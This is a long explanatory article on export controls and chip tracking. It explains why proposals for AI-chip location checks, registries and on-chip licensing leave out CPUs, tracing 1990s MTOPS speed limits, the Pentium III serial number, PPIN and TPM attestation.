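# Why chip tracking and on-chip controls leave out general-purpose processors

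## What chip tracking is, and how a CPU differs from an AI accelerator

Chip tracking is how a government or manufacturer finds out where an advanced computer chip is, and who holds it, after it is sold abroad. The United States requires exporters to get a licence before they ship the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other countries. Smugglers have still moved these chips into China, often after a lawful sale to a buyer in another country. Legislators and researchers have therefore proposed location checks, official chip registers, and chips that run only while they have current permission.

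Nearly all of these proposals apply to AI accelerators, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, which are designed mainly for the arithmetic of AI models. They leave out the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. An AI server contains both, so a rule could track its GPUs across a border but not its CPUs. Several designers also now put a unit for AI arithmetic inside the CPU. The proposals treat the two chips differently partly because of what each chip does and partly because of how export law classifies them.

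### What the two chips do

A CPU is designed to handle varied work. A program may open a file, compare two numbers, jump to different code depending on the result, and then wait for a message from the network. Each CPU core (a server chip contains dozens, and each can run its own program) therefore devotes much of its circuitry to fetching instructions, predicting which way the next jump will go and keeping recently used data nearby. An accelerator has far less of this circuitry and instead has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on different numbers at the same time. It would run an operating system poorly, and it usually depends on a CPU to start its programs and supply its data.

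AI work suits the accelerator because most of it is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and a neural network stores what it has learned in matrices whose entries are called weights. When a language model processes a word, the computer represents the word as a list of numbers. It calculates each number in a new list by multiplying every number in the old list by a weight and adding up the products. It then makes some minor adjustments and moves on to the next matrix. The elementary step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total (D = A × B + C). Turning a list of 1,000 numbers into another list of 1,000 takes 1,000 of these steps for each output, or a million in total, for one word and one fairly small matrix. Training a model requires the same multiplications plus roughly twice as many more, to work out how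 each weight should change.

Those million steps hardly depend on one another. Each output can be computed without the others, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute them in parallel. The calculation also contains almost no decisions, so the CPU's machinery for handling jumps is of little use.

Engineers who train or deploy a model typically pass the heavy calculation from the CPU to accelerators, and one CPU often coordinates four or more of them, according to a 2024 analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Moving large amounts of data between chips takes time, and the delay matters most in inference (running a finished model to answer its users), because people expect a quick reply. Programmers also find it harder to write code that hands work to an accelerator than code that does the same calculation on the CPU.

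Some designers have responded by adding a matrix engine to the CPU core, a unit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers. An ordinary instruction multiplies one pair of numbers, a vector instruction multiplies a row of pairs at once, and a matrix instruction multiplies the rows of one small table by the columns of another. Intel built its version, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), into its fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies, offers the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), and Tachyum designed its Prodigy CPU with a large matrix processor in every core. A Xeon with AMX still boots the operating system and serves web pages or databases like any other server processor, and its owner may never use the matrix engine.

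Even with the engine, CPUs still lag behind accelerators in some ways. Accelerators usually come with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor to keep the arithmetic units supplied. Very few CPUs have it, according to CSET, though Intel has introduced some Xeons that do. A CPU's theoretical peak speed assumes that all the numbers are already in the core's registers, so a real program that has to fetch them from ordinary memory will most likely run slower. In the cases CSET knew of in 2024, CPUs doing AI work were used mainly for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Naver, a South Korean cloud company, was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for certain AI applications, and Alibaba Cloud was advertising the fifth-generation Xeon as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for deploying models.

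### Diversion, and the measures against it

The tracking proposals address one problem, diversion, which is the movement of a legally sold chip to a user or country that isn't allowed to have it. A typical case starts with a lawful shipment to an approved buyer and continues through a string of resales. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported scheme involving 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler created a Malaysian shell company, which bought the chips through a reseller and put them in a data centre in Malaysia so that inspectors would see them where they expected to. The smuggler then sent the chips on to China.

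Exporters are meant to catch such buyers by checking names against the Entity List, a blacklist kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But a smuggler can create a new company online within hours or days, while investigators may need years to uncover it and add it to the list. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a policy institute, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Estimates of smuggling are therefore rough. The same article cites a CNAS estimate of about 100,000 controlled GPUs smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. Prosecutions reveal individual cases but not the total. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026)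 reports that in March 2026 a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer faced an indictment for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

Location verification means any method of confirming that an exported chip is where it is supposed to be. In the version researchers discuss most, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends the chip a signal and times the reply to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance. CNAS notes that this can show a chip is not in China without revealing its exact position or anything about what it is computing. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but smugglers can fake its signals, and data centre walls often block them. A failed check gives investigators a lead but does not stop the chip from working, so CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses the method as an enforcement tool for regulators.

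A chip registry is a record of each chip's identity, owner and intended location, which the parties update at each transfer. It resembles a register of motor vehicles and needs no new function in the chip. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who sponsors the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking bill, in the House of Representatives, proposed something close to this in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). His amendment would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of the location and current end-user of each covered product, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. A registry depends on honest reports or physical inspection, so the amendment also provides for periodic on-site audits and for attestations by trusted companies that all their chips are accounted for. One visit is not always enough, since the chips in the Malaysian scheme were in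 the declared building when the inspectors came.

Under on-chip licensing, a chip runs, or runs at full speed, only while it holds a valid signed permission. In the variant that CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, and it slows down or turns off once it has done the authorised amount of work. A smuggled chip would therefore lose its value when its licence ran out, even if nobody found it. Licensing also gives the issuer some control over hardware that a customer has paid for. Nothing in Huizenga's text directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, and he gives as examples a kill switch and geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. CNAS is more favourable, but still advises policymakers to begin with location checks and to fund research on more ambitious mechanisms before anyone relies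 on them.

These measures are limited to accelerators by the legal categories the proposals apply to, not by their definitions. In principle, a CPU could also answer a landmark server or be listed in a registry.

### How export law sorts chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods, software and technology whose export it controls. Each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number. According to the BIS guide *Classify your item*, the first digit gives the broad category, the letter gives the product group, and the last three digits identify the specific entry. In 3A090, the code for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. The letter would be D for software and E for technology. A product that fits no entry is labelled EAR99, and exporters can send most such products abroad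 without a licence unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted.

A companion code, 4A090, covers computers that contain 3A090 chips. A server with controlled GPUs is therefore controlled as one machine, including its CPUs. 4A090 would not cover the same CPUs on this basis if they were sold in a server without such GPUs.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's code, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain buyers. The rule also applies to shipments to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than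 a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the amount as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the BIS score that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is the combined score of 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each.

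Performance and intended use also decide whether a chip belongs in 3A090 at all. In the version of the entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the category covers any listed type of chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a lower TPP if its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is high enough and its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 4 is covered if its maker sells it for data centres, but not if the maker sells the same silicon for gaming PCs.

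Server CPUs are an awkward fit for this double test. Their makers sell them for data centres, and their matrix engines' operations add to their scores. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) text lists GPUs, tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's AI chips), neural processors and programmable chips, among others, but not CPUs. BIS does name CPUs in 3A991.p, a separate and much lighter category that it maintains for anti-terrorism purposes. CSET took this difference as a sign that BIS either did not mean to control CPUs under 3A090 or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for some years, though it read the rule as applying to any CPU that crossed them. Huizenga starts from the same two codes, 3A090 and 4A090, but excludes CPUs by name.

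### Who decides

BIS writes the export rules, decides how to classify a product when a company asks, issues licences and enforces the controls. AI Frontiers calls it badly underfunded and argues that location data would help it choose which suspicious cases to pursue. Congress makes the law under which BIS works and can order it to act, as the Chip Security Act would. The bill would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee that advanced the bill in March 2026, said its purpose was to make sure that exported chips do not end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances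 Chip Security Act*, 2026). By early December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

Chip designers would do much of the practical work because they write the firmware, the built-in low-level software that would let a chip respond to a location check. Huizenga would place no duty on a factory that only manufactures another company's design. Nvidia, Intel and AMD all design both accelerators and CPUs, so the tracking rules could cover some of each company's products but not others. Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence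 software, which can track the location of processors for government audits.

Policy institutes have worked out many of the technical designs. CNAS, CSET, the Institute for Progress and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have published or spoken on how to detect smuggled chips. The landmark server, which they first discussed as a research idea, now appears in the text before Congress. Like the legislators, these institutes have focused mostly on accelerators. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that as industry worried about how far the Chip Security Act would reach, the bill's supporters stressed that they had only ever aimed it at GPUs of the kind used in AI data centres.

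## The 1990s to 2006: When the United States controlled ordinary processors by speed

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to track GPUs for AI data centres, but American export controls once covered any sufficiently fast computer, whatever kind of processor it contained. In the 1990s a company needed a licence to sell such a computer to certain countries, because foreign militaries could use it to design weapons and break codes. PC processors kept getting faster, and by 1999 a few desktop computers exceeded one of the limits. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), examined these controls repeatedly. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the President revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising the threshold nearly a thousandfold.

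### How exporters measured speed

Exporters had to work out each computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP), a speed score in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The score was theoretical because they calculated it from the processor's design, in particular the time each arithmetic operation took, instead of timing a real program.

*Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), sets out the official method. The exporter first found the rate at which each computing element, typically a unit that does arithmetic, could work. For an element that handled only fixed-point numbers (in practice mostly whole numbers), the rate was 1 ÷ (3 × t), where t was the time for one addition in microseconds. An element that took 0.01 microseconds per addition therefore had a rate of about 33 million operations per second. The exporter then adjusted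 the rate for word length, the number of bits in each number, so that operations on longer numbers counted for more. If the computer had several computing elements, the exporter finally combined their scores into one. Controllers for disks, communications or video displays did not count.

The 733 MHz version of Intel's Pentium III, a common PC processor, was on sale in October 1999 and had a score of 1,710 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to manufacturers' estimates in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). That is about two and a third theoretical operations per clock cycle (733 × 2⅓ ≈ 1,710). The same ratio fits the 550 MHz and 750 MHz versions of the Pentium III Xeon, the server model. At that ratio, a Pentium III would pass 2,000 MTOPS, an important limit at the time, at about 857 MHz. Intel already expected to sell a 1,000 MHz successor in the second half of 2000.

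A computer's score rose almost in proportion to its number of processors. One 750 MHz Xeon had an estimated 1,750 MTOPS, two had 3,250, and eight had 12,251, or seven times the score of one. A company could therefore build a restricted computer out of processors that were each well under the limit.

### Four tiers of countries and a rising limit

In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. According to the same notice, the United States was already seeking agreement on 2,000. Much lower limits applied to some buyers. Exports to Iran and Syria needed a licence at 6 MTOPS and above, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s PC processor.

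President Clinton announced a broader reform in October 1995, which took effect the following January. According to GAO, it sorted countries into four tiers. Computer exports to tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to tier 2, which included countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and exports there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones. The government essentially prohibited sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya.

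Congress thought this left too much to the exporter's judgement of who was a civilian. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997, required companies to notify the Commerce Department before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments reviewed each notice, and if any of them objected, the company had to apply for a licence. From then until August 1999 the government approved the export of 4,092 such computers to tier 3, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 of the total, about 3.4 percent, went through licensing because of a possible military or other sensitive use.

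The act also slowed changes to the limits. Before raising the tier 3 level, the President had to send Congress a report on whether other countries could already supply such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The table below gives the tier 3 limits after the 1995 reform, beside the scores of computers and chips on sale or expected at the time.

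| Date of change | Tier 3 licence limit (MTOPS) | Commercial products for comparison (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | October 1999: Pentium III at 733 MHz, 1,710; server with eight 550 MHz Xeons, 8,983 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | Expected by July 2000: server with eight 750 MHz Xeons, 12,251; with four, 6,250 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Expected by July 2000: Motorola G4 at 750 MHz, 4,630 |
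| January 2001 | 85,000 | Expected in late 2000: Intel Willamette at 1,000 MHz, 2,667; with two processors, 5,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Server with 32 Intel Itanium processors, nearly 190,000 |

Officials took these numbers largely from manufacturers' plans. The 12,300 limit, for example, came from the expected speed of a server with eight Intel processors, and GAO notes that the two limits announced in July 1999 roughly match the four- and eight-processor machines Intel's customers would be selling a year later. From August 2000 the limits were well above the speed of any single desktop PC, so later increases mostly helped companies that sold servers. Meanwhile the government removed the controls on less sensitive countries. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set the tier 2 limit at 45,000 MTOPS in October 2000, and three months later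 the government moved every tier 2 country into tier 1.

PC processors eventually passed even the last of these limits. Intel lists a CTP of 218,000 MTOPS for its Pentium Gold G5620, a much later budget desktop chip. That single chip scores higher than the 32-processor server that officials had in mind in 2002.

### The Power Mac G4

The best-known case of an ordinary computer caught by the rules is Apple's Power Mac G4, which went on sale in 1999. In its launch announcement, Apple called the processor the first "supercomputer on a chip". The slowest model ran at 400 MHz, little more than half the clock speed of the fastest Pentium III in GAO's list, but its score of 2,469 MTOPS was 44 percent higher. The G4 had a unit, which Apple called the Velocity Engine, that applied one instruction to several short numbers at once, and these operations counted toward its CTP score.

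Apple claimed in an advertisement that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time, and that Pentium PCs were harmless. The script appears in Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes the episode as a ban on sales in 50 countries.

The rules that GAO describes were milder than that. By the time the G4 went on sale, a civilian in any of the 50 tier 3 countries could buy a computer of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence if the seller notified Commerce and no department objected. Military customers there did need a licence, and tier 4 was closed to nearly everyone. AMD's 700 MHz Athlon, a processor for Windows PCs, also crossed 2,000 MTOPS, with a score of 2,130. Apple defined a supercomputer as a machine that performs a billion floating-point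 operations per second, but the regulations used a different test. Clinton had announced the higher limits in July, before the launch, but the 6,500 MTOPS level for military buyers and notices took effect only in January 2000. Apple therefore faced the restrictions for a few months, on a computer that it was also selling to designers and photographers.

### Whether anyone could control a commodity

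The case for raising the limits drew heavily on two studies that the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart concluded that the government could not effectively control exports of certain computers, and they tried to define where effective control began. They also reviewed what government agencies needed fast computers for. Both questions matter in setting a limit, because a limit below the speed of machines that anyone can obtain burdens sellers without stopping buyers, and a limit above the speed that weapons designers need protects very little.

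A second Stanford study, completed in 1998, listed factors that affect how hard a computer is to control. According to GAO, they include its size, price and age, the number already installed, the vendor's distribution channels, and how much the owner depends on the vendor for support. A room-sized supercomputer comes from one of a handful of companies, whose engineers may have to install and maintain it, so the seller has some idea where it is. A small server may pass through several dealers, and its owner can move or resell it without telling the manufacturer.

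The same study gave two other arguments against control. Foreign companies might sell equally fast computers from countries that did not apply the American rules, and a buyer might start with a slow computer and add processors later. The 1999 export rules left plenty of room for adding processors. Companies could send processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian users in China or Russia, and the government did not generally control the other parts of four- and eight-processor computers. A 550 MHz Xeon was rated at 1,283 MTOPS, so a company could legally export eight of them as parts, which together made a computer of 8,983 MTOPS. A company that shipped the same computer complete had to notify Commerce first, and needed a licence if the buyer was military.

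The President's 1999 report to Congress accepted that the newly decontrolled computers had military uses. It concluded that no speed limit could separate militarily useful computers from harmless ones, because militaries used computers of every speed. The Stanford researchers had found that design work on a strike aircraft ran on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which would be slower than a four-processor server with 750 MHz Xeons. The administration raised the limits because it judged that computers in this range had become too common to control.

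GAO did not think the administration had proved this. The law defined neither "widely available" nor "uncontrollable", and the evidence for both was thinner than officials suggested. The Defense Department said companies would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions, but an industry study it had used predicted sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor systems and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor systems. Three large sellers told GAO that customers could not simply add a Pentium III to an eight-processor machine, because the processor first had to go back to the company for modification. Foreign competition was also limited, because American companies and their partners dominated most of the market, and the German and Japanese suppliers in the President's report were subject to export controls of their own.

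The 2002 increase had an even weaker basis. Industry representatives had told Defense officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and the President's report named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to, citing a lack of software and customers. Very few buyers in the countries concerned also wanted computers that fast. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China.

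Whether the controls slowed anyone down depends mainly on how well a cluster, a group of smaller computers working together over a network, could replace a single fast computer. The State Department argued that the controls were ineffective simply because buyers could build clusters. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster's capabilities were not comparable to those of a single fast computer. GAO sided with Defense, reporting that some countries of concern had found clusters difficult to build. Experts told GAO that running a cluster could be even harder, because operators without a vendor's software had to do key tasks by hand. GAO also cites a 2001 Energy Department finding that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers.

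This is reasonable evidence that the limits made fast computing more difficult for some governments. It does not show how long they delayed any weapons programme, and the administration had not completed the studies that might have shown this. The high approval rate also suggests that by 2001 licensing seldom stopped a sale and mostly let officials attach conditions to it.

### Adjusted peak performance

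By 2002 almost nobody defended MTOPS as a measure, not even the officials who still had to use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that chipmakers had added multimedia instructions, which perform many operations on short numbers, to cheap processors. The CTP formula counted these operations, so it could overstate the scientific computing power of commodity systems by as much as a factor of two. It probably also understated the power of specially built vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to long rows of numbers. A collection of ordinary microprocessors could therefore get the same rating as a machine of far greater military value.

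Officials considered several replacements, including counting the processors in a computer and factoring in the speed of its memory or internal connections. These were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. In April 2006 the bureau adopted adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only double-precision floating-point operations, the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations typically use. The exporter takes each processor's peak rate, multiplies it by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, and adds up the results. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion such operations per second after weighting. Short multimedia instructions did not make a PC chip count as a vector processor.

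The weights reflect how computers perform on real work, where they fall short of their peak rates. The bureau's experts found that vector supercomputers did better than others on some important applications. They chose 0.9 for vector systems after looking at these applications and at Linpack, a standard test of how fast a computer solves a large set of equations. The 0.3 for other machines roughly approximated how they compared with vector systems across a representative range of programs.

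The threefold difference in weight also had a policy reason. The government wanted to free the computers it could not control while still controlling the special-order systems it could, and the different weights helped to separate them. Under the new tier 3 licence limit of 0.75 WT, a computer made of ordinary processors could reach a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.3) before it needed a licence, while a vector machine would reach the limit at about 0.83 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.9). One processor mentioned in the rule, a 4 GHz dual-core Itanium that chipmakers expected to be in production by the end of 2007, had an APP of 0.0384 WT, so a computer with nineteen of them would still have been under the limit.

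The bureau still had to choose a limit under the new formula. It said that 0.75 WT took account of the Chinese clusters of commodity computers on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), officials had not documented how they derived the number from that evidence, and the machines' operators had supplied the data themselves. Commerce replied that the Top500's organisers made random checks and that government tests on comparable systems had given consistent results. GAO also found that 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 could now go to countries such as China and Russia without a licence. BIS raised the APP limit again in 2016, after another report to Congress under the 1998 act.

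### What was specific to CPUs

Much of this trouble came from trying to control a commodity. Intel sold versions of the same processor for office PCs and for restricted servers, and nearly all its customers had ordinary uses for them. Dealers had little reason to ask where a machine would end up, and an official who blocked one sale could not stop the buyer from finding the same parts elsewhere. The errors in CTP also affected mainly commodity chips, because manufacturers had added multimedia instructions to them. By the Stanford criteria, a product would be easier to control if a few companies sold it to a limited number of large customers and continued to support it, but less so if it became cheap and common.

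Other problems with speed-based controls apply to any chip. A fixed limit goes out of date as manufacturers improve their products, and Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* makes the same complaint about current technology controls, which have needed repeated adjustment. Theoretical speed can be a poor measure of useful work, and TPP, the score in today's AI-chip rules, is also a peak figure. Buyers can combine chips that are each under the limit, though the cluster dispute shows that the result may be harder to use than one fast machine.

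It was also hard to find out what happened to a computer after its sale, a problem that had little to do with its processor. Licences for the fastest computers often specified where the machine had to stay, and American officials were supposed to visit and check. In China, the government decided when they could visit. Commerce's head of export enforcement described this to a congressional commission in January 2002. According to GAO, more than 700 checks were still outstanding at the time.

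## 1999 to 2026: Serial numbers, location attestation and paid activation inside CPUs

In 2002 American officials still checked on exported computers by visiting them, although processors already had a little of what an electronic check would need. Intel had put a readable serial number into the Pentium III in 1999. Over the next two decades, Intel and AMD added ways for their server CPUs to identify themselves and sign statements about the software they were running, and Intel added a way to unlock features after sale. The companies built these capabilities to serve IT departments and cloud customers and to increase their own revenue, without export control in mind.

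### The Pentium III serial number

Intel announced the processor serial number in January 1999. *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (High, 2000), a set of answers Intel had sent to PC makers the previous year, gives two main uses. Companies could use the number to keep track of their machines, and online services could check it along with a customer's name and password.

The serial number was 96 bits long, and any program could read it with CPUID, an instruction that software already used to identify the type of processor. Intel (1999) told programmers to run the instruction twice. The first run returned 32 bits that gave the chip's family, model and revision, and the second returned the other 64, so two chips of the same model and revision differed only in those 64 bits. System software could switch the number off by setting one bit in a control register, and it stayed off until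 the processor was reset, usually by restarting the PC. Intel also warned programmers not to assume that the number was unique, because a chip running outside its rated conditions might report a wrong or duplicate one.

Three privacy groups, Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Privacy International, announced a boycott of the Pentium III on 25 January. In CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999), Jason Catlett of Junkbusters called the serial number "toxic to privacy" because people assume they are anonymous online. A website could read the number only by sending a program to the visitor's PC, and only if the PC's owner had left the feature on. But websites that did this could recognise the same machine each time, whatever name its owner used.

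Intel had planned to ship the chip with the number on, but the same day it agreed that its control program for Windows would turn the number off at every start. Gladman (1999) described a gap in this protection in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, written for a British civil liberties group. Intel recommended that the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC, leave the number on. Any installed program could therefore ask Windows to run it early in start-up and read the number before the control program hid it. Some PCs also reset the processor when they woke from sleep, which turned the number back on. High replied that the control program checked every 15 seconds and would turn the number off again.

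Privacy groups accused Intel of misleading the public about the change, according to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999). The Center for Democracy and Technology asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate. Computerworld New Zealand's *Pentium III serial number protest gains* reports that two more organisations joined it in alleging an unfair and deceptive trade practice. High replied that only the FTC could file a complaint and that it had not done so.

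The cryptographer Bruce Schneier questioned whether a reported serial number could be trusted, while most of the argument was about who could read it. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared the scheme to a national identity card that shopkeepers may not look at, so they can only ask customers for their number and accept the answer. A website that asked for a processor's number received it from software on the PC, which the owner could change to return any number. The chip could not sign the number to prove it was genuine. A smuggler could deceive a tracking system in the same way, by having a server in China return the number of a chip in Malaysia.

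The number was more useful to someone who had the chip in hand and could put it in a computer they trusted. Schneier thought its one good use was a database of stolen processors, which were valuable enough at the time for thieves to hijack trucks for them. Dealers and computer makers could look up each chip before buying it, as they would a car's identification number. This is close to what researchers now call a chip registry. Gladman also saw considerable value in such a database, but both understood that Intel did not intend to pursue the idea. Schneier doubted that computers were dangerous enough to track individually like cars or handguns.

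Intel left the serial number out of its next processor, the Pentium 4, code-named Willamette. It kept the number in the Pentium III, according to Nextgov's *Intel* (2000). An unnamed Intel source told Wired in April 2000, in a report preserved on the mailing list Politech (2000), that the gains would not make up for "the bad rep". Officially, Intel said that newer technologies did the job better. In The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), a spokesman denied that pressure from privacy groups was the cause, though he admitted to "an element of negativity". Microsoft told the same reporter that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. The two explanations seem compatible, since Intel had little reason to put up with bad publicity for a feature that almost no software used.

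### The number in today's server CPUs

Intel later brought serial numbers back in its server chips, with much less controversy. Phoronix's *Convenient Intel PPIN Reporting To Come With Linux 5.18* traces the Protected Processor Identification Number (PPIN) to the Ivy Bridge generation of Xeons, from the early 2010s, and notes that AMD has an equivalent. According to Lenovo Press' *Enabling PPIN on ThinkSystem Servers*, the factory sets the number in fuses on the silicon, and nobody can change it afterwards. It is unique only within one series of CPUs, so a registry would have to record the series as well.

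In 2022 Tony Luck, an Intel engineer, proposed a change to Linux that would let administrators read the number from an ordinary file, for inventory control in large clusters (Luck 2022, *x86/sysfs*). He took some care over privacy by letting only the system's administrator read the file. A BIOS setting may also let the owner lock the number off. Some desktop and laptop chips have the number too, but the BIOS in the finished product disables it. According to the accepted version (Luck 2022, *topology/sysfs*), the file is restricted to administrators in case people were still worried about a serial number.

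A company or an inspector could therefore make a list of the server CPUs in a data centre today without new hardware. Checking that list from another country would be harder, because Schneier's objection still applies. The operating system passes on the number, and the owner controls the operating system.

### Trusted platform modules and the location tag

When Intel dropped the Pentium III serial number, it pointed to the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group, as a source of better technology. The alliance's work led to the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that is usually on the motherboard. It holds secret keys and signs messages with them, but software cannot read the keys. A remote computer can therefore check the signature without trusting the operating system that passes it on.

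Server owners use the TPM for measured boot, which records what software a machine loaded as it started. Each component measures the next before running it, by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The TPM does not simply store each new fingerprint. It combines it with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = hash(old value followed by new fingerprint)

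Malicious software that loads late in the process cannot set the register to a chosen value, because its own fingerprint, or that of whatever loaded it, is already part of the result. To get the right final value, a server must load the right components in the right order. On servers with Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, low-level code inside the CPU, called microcode, takes the first measurement.

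*Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2015) describes remote attestation, in which another computer checks the result. The checking computer sends an unpredictable number, which the TPM signs along with its register values. Because the number is new each time, a server cannot reuse an old reply. The checking computer then confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, recalculates the register values from the server's log, and compares each fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

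A successful check shows that a machine with a genuine TPM started with approved software, but not that the software is free of security holes. An attacker who breaks in after start-up may leave no trace in the registers. Someone also has to keep the list of approved fingerprints up to date for every version of every component. Tracking CPUs this way is also difficult because a TPM on the motherboard identifies the motherboard, and a smuggler could move the processors to another board.

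Bartock and colleagues added a location to this process in a project for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like the export control bureau, is part of the Commerce Department. Their partners included Intel. They focused on cloud computing, where the provider may move a customer's work from a server in one country to one in another with different privacy laws. A customer might want proof that its data had stayed in the United States.

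Their solution was a geotag, a record of the server's location that an administrator writes into the TPM's permanent memory while setting up the machine. Each time the server starts the hypervisor, the software that lets several customers' virtual machines share one computer, the TPM adds the tag to its registers, so the signed reply covers the tag as well as the software. One version of the test system had three Dell servers, each with two Intel Xeon processors, and a control program that enforced location rules. One rule let a virtual machine move only between servers that had passed the software check and had tags for the United States and Maryland. If a user tried to break the rules, the program blocked the action and showed an error message. The team suggested repeating the measurements often, for example every five minutes.

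This protects a customer against mistakes and remote tampering with the tag, but it does not measure where the server is. The tag contains the location the administrator entered, so a server driven from Maryland to Mexico would still return a correctly signed "Maryland", however often it was checked. The project also assumed that the organisation running the servers wanted the tags to be right. In a diversion case, that organisation might be the shell company, whose staff could enter any location they liked. Timing a chip's replies, as researchers have proposed for AI accelerators, would avoid this problem because the owner does not supply the location.

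### Attestation by the CPU itself

A TPM protects a record of the software, but a cloud provider may still be able to read a customer's data while the server processes it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The CPU encrypts the memory that a protected program uses, so the provider's staff and software cannot read it. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program, while its newer Trust Domain Extensions and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

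Before sending any data, customers need to know that they are dealing with real protected hardware. The CPU therefore measures the code at the start and produces a signed report containing the measurement, the version of the processor's security firmware and a fresh number chosen by the customer. The signature traces back to a secret inside that particular processor, and the customer checks it against certificates from Intel or AMD.

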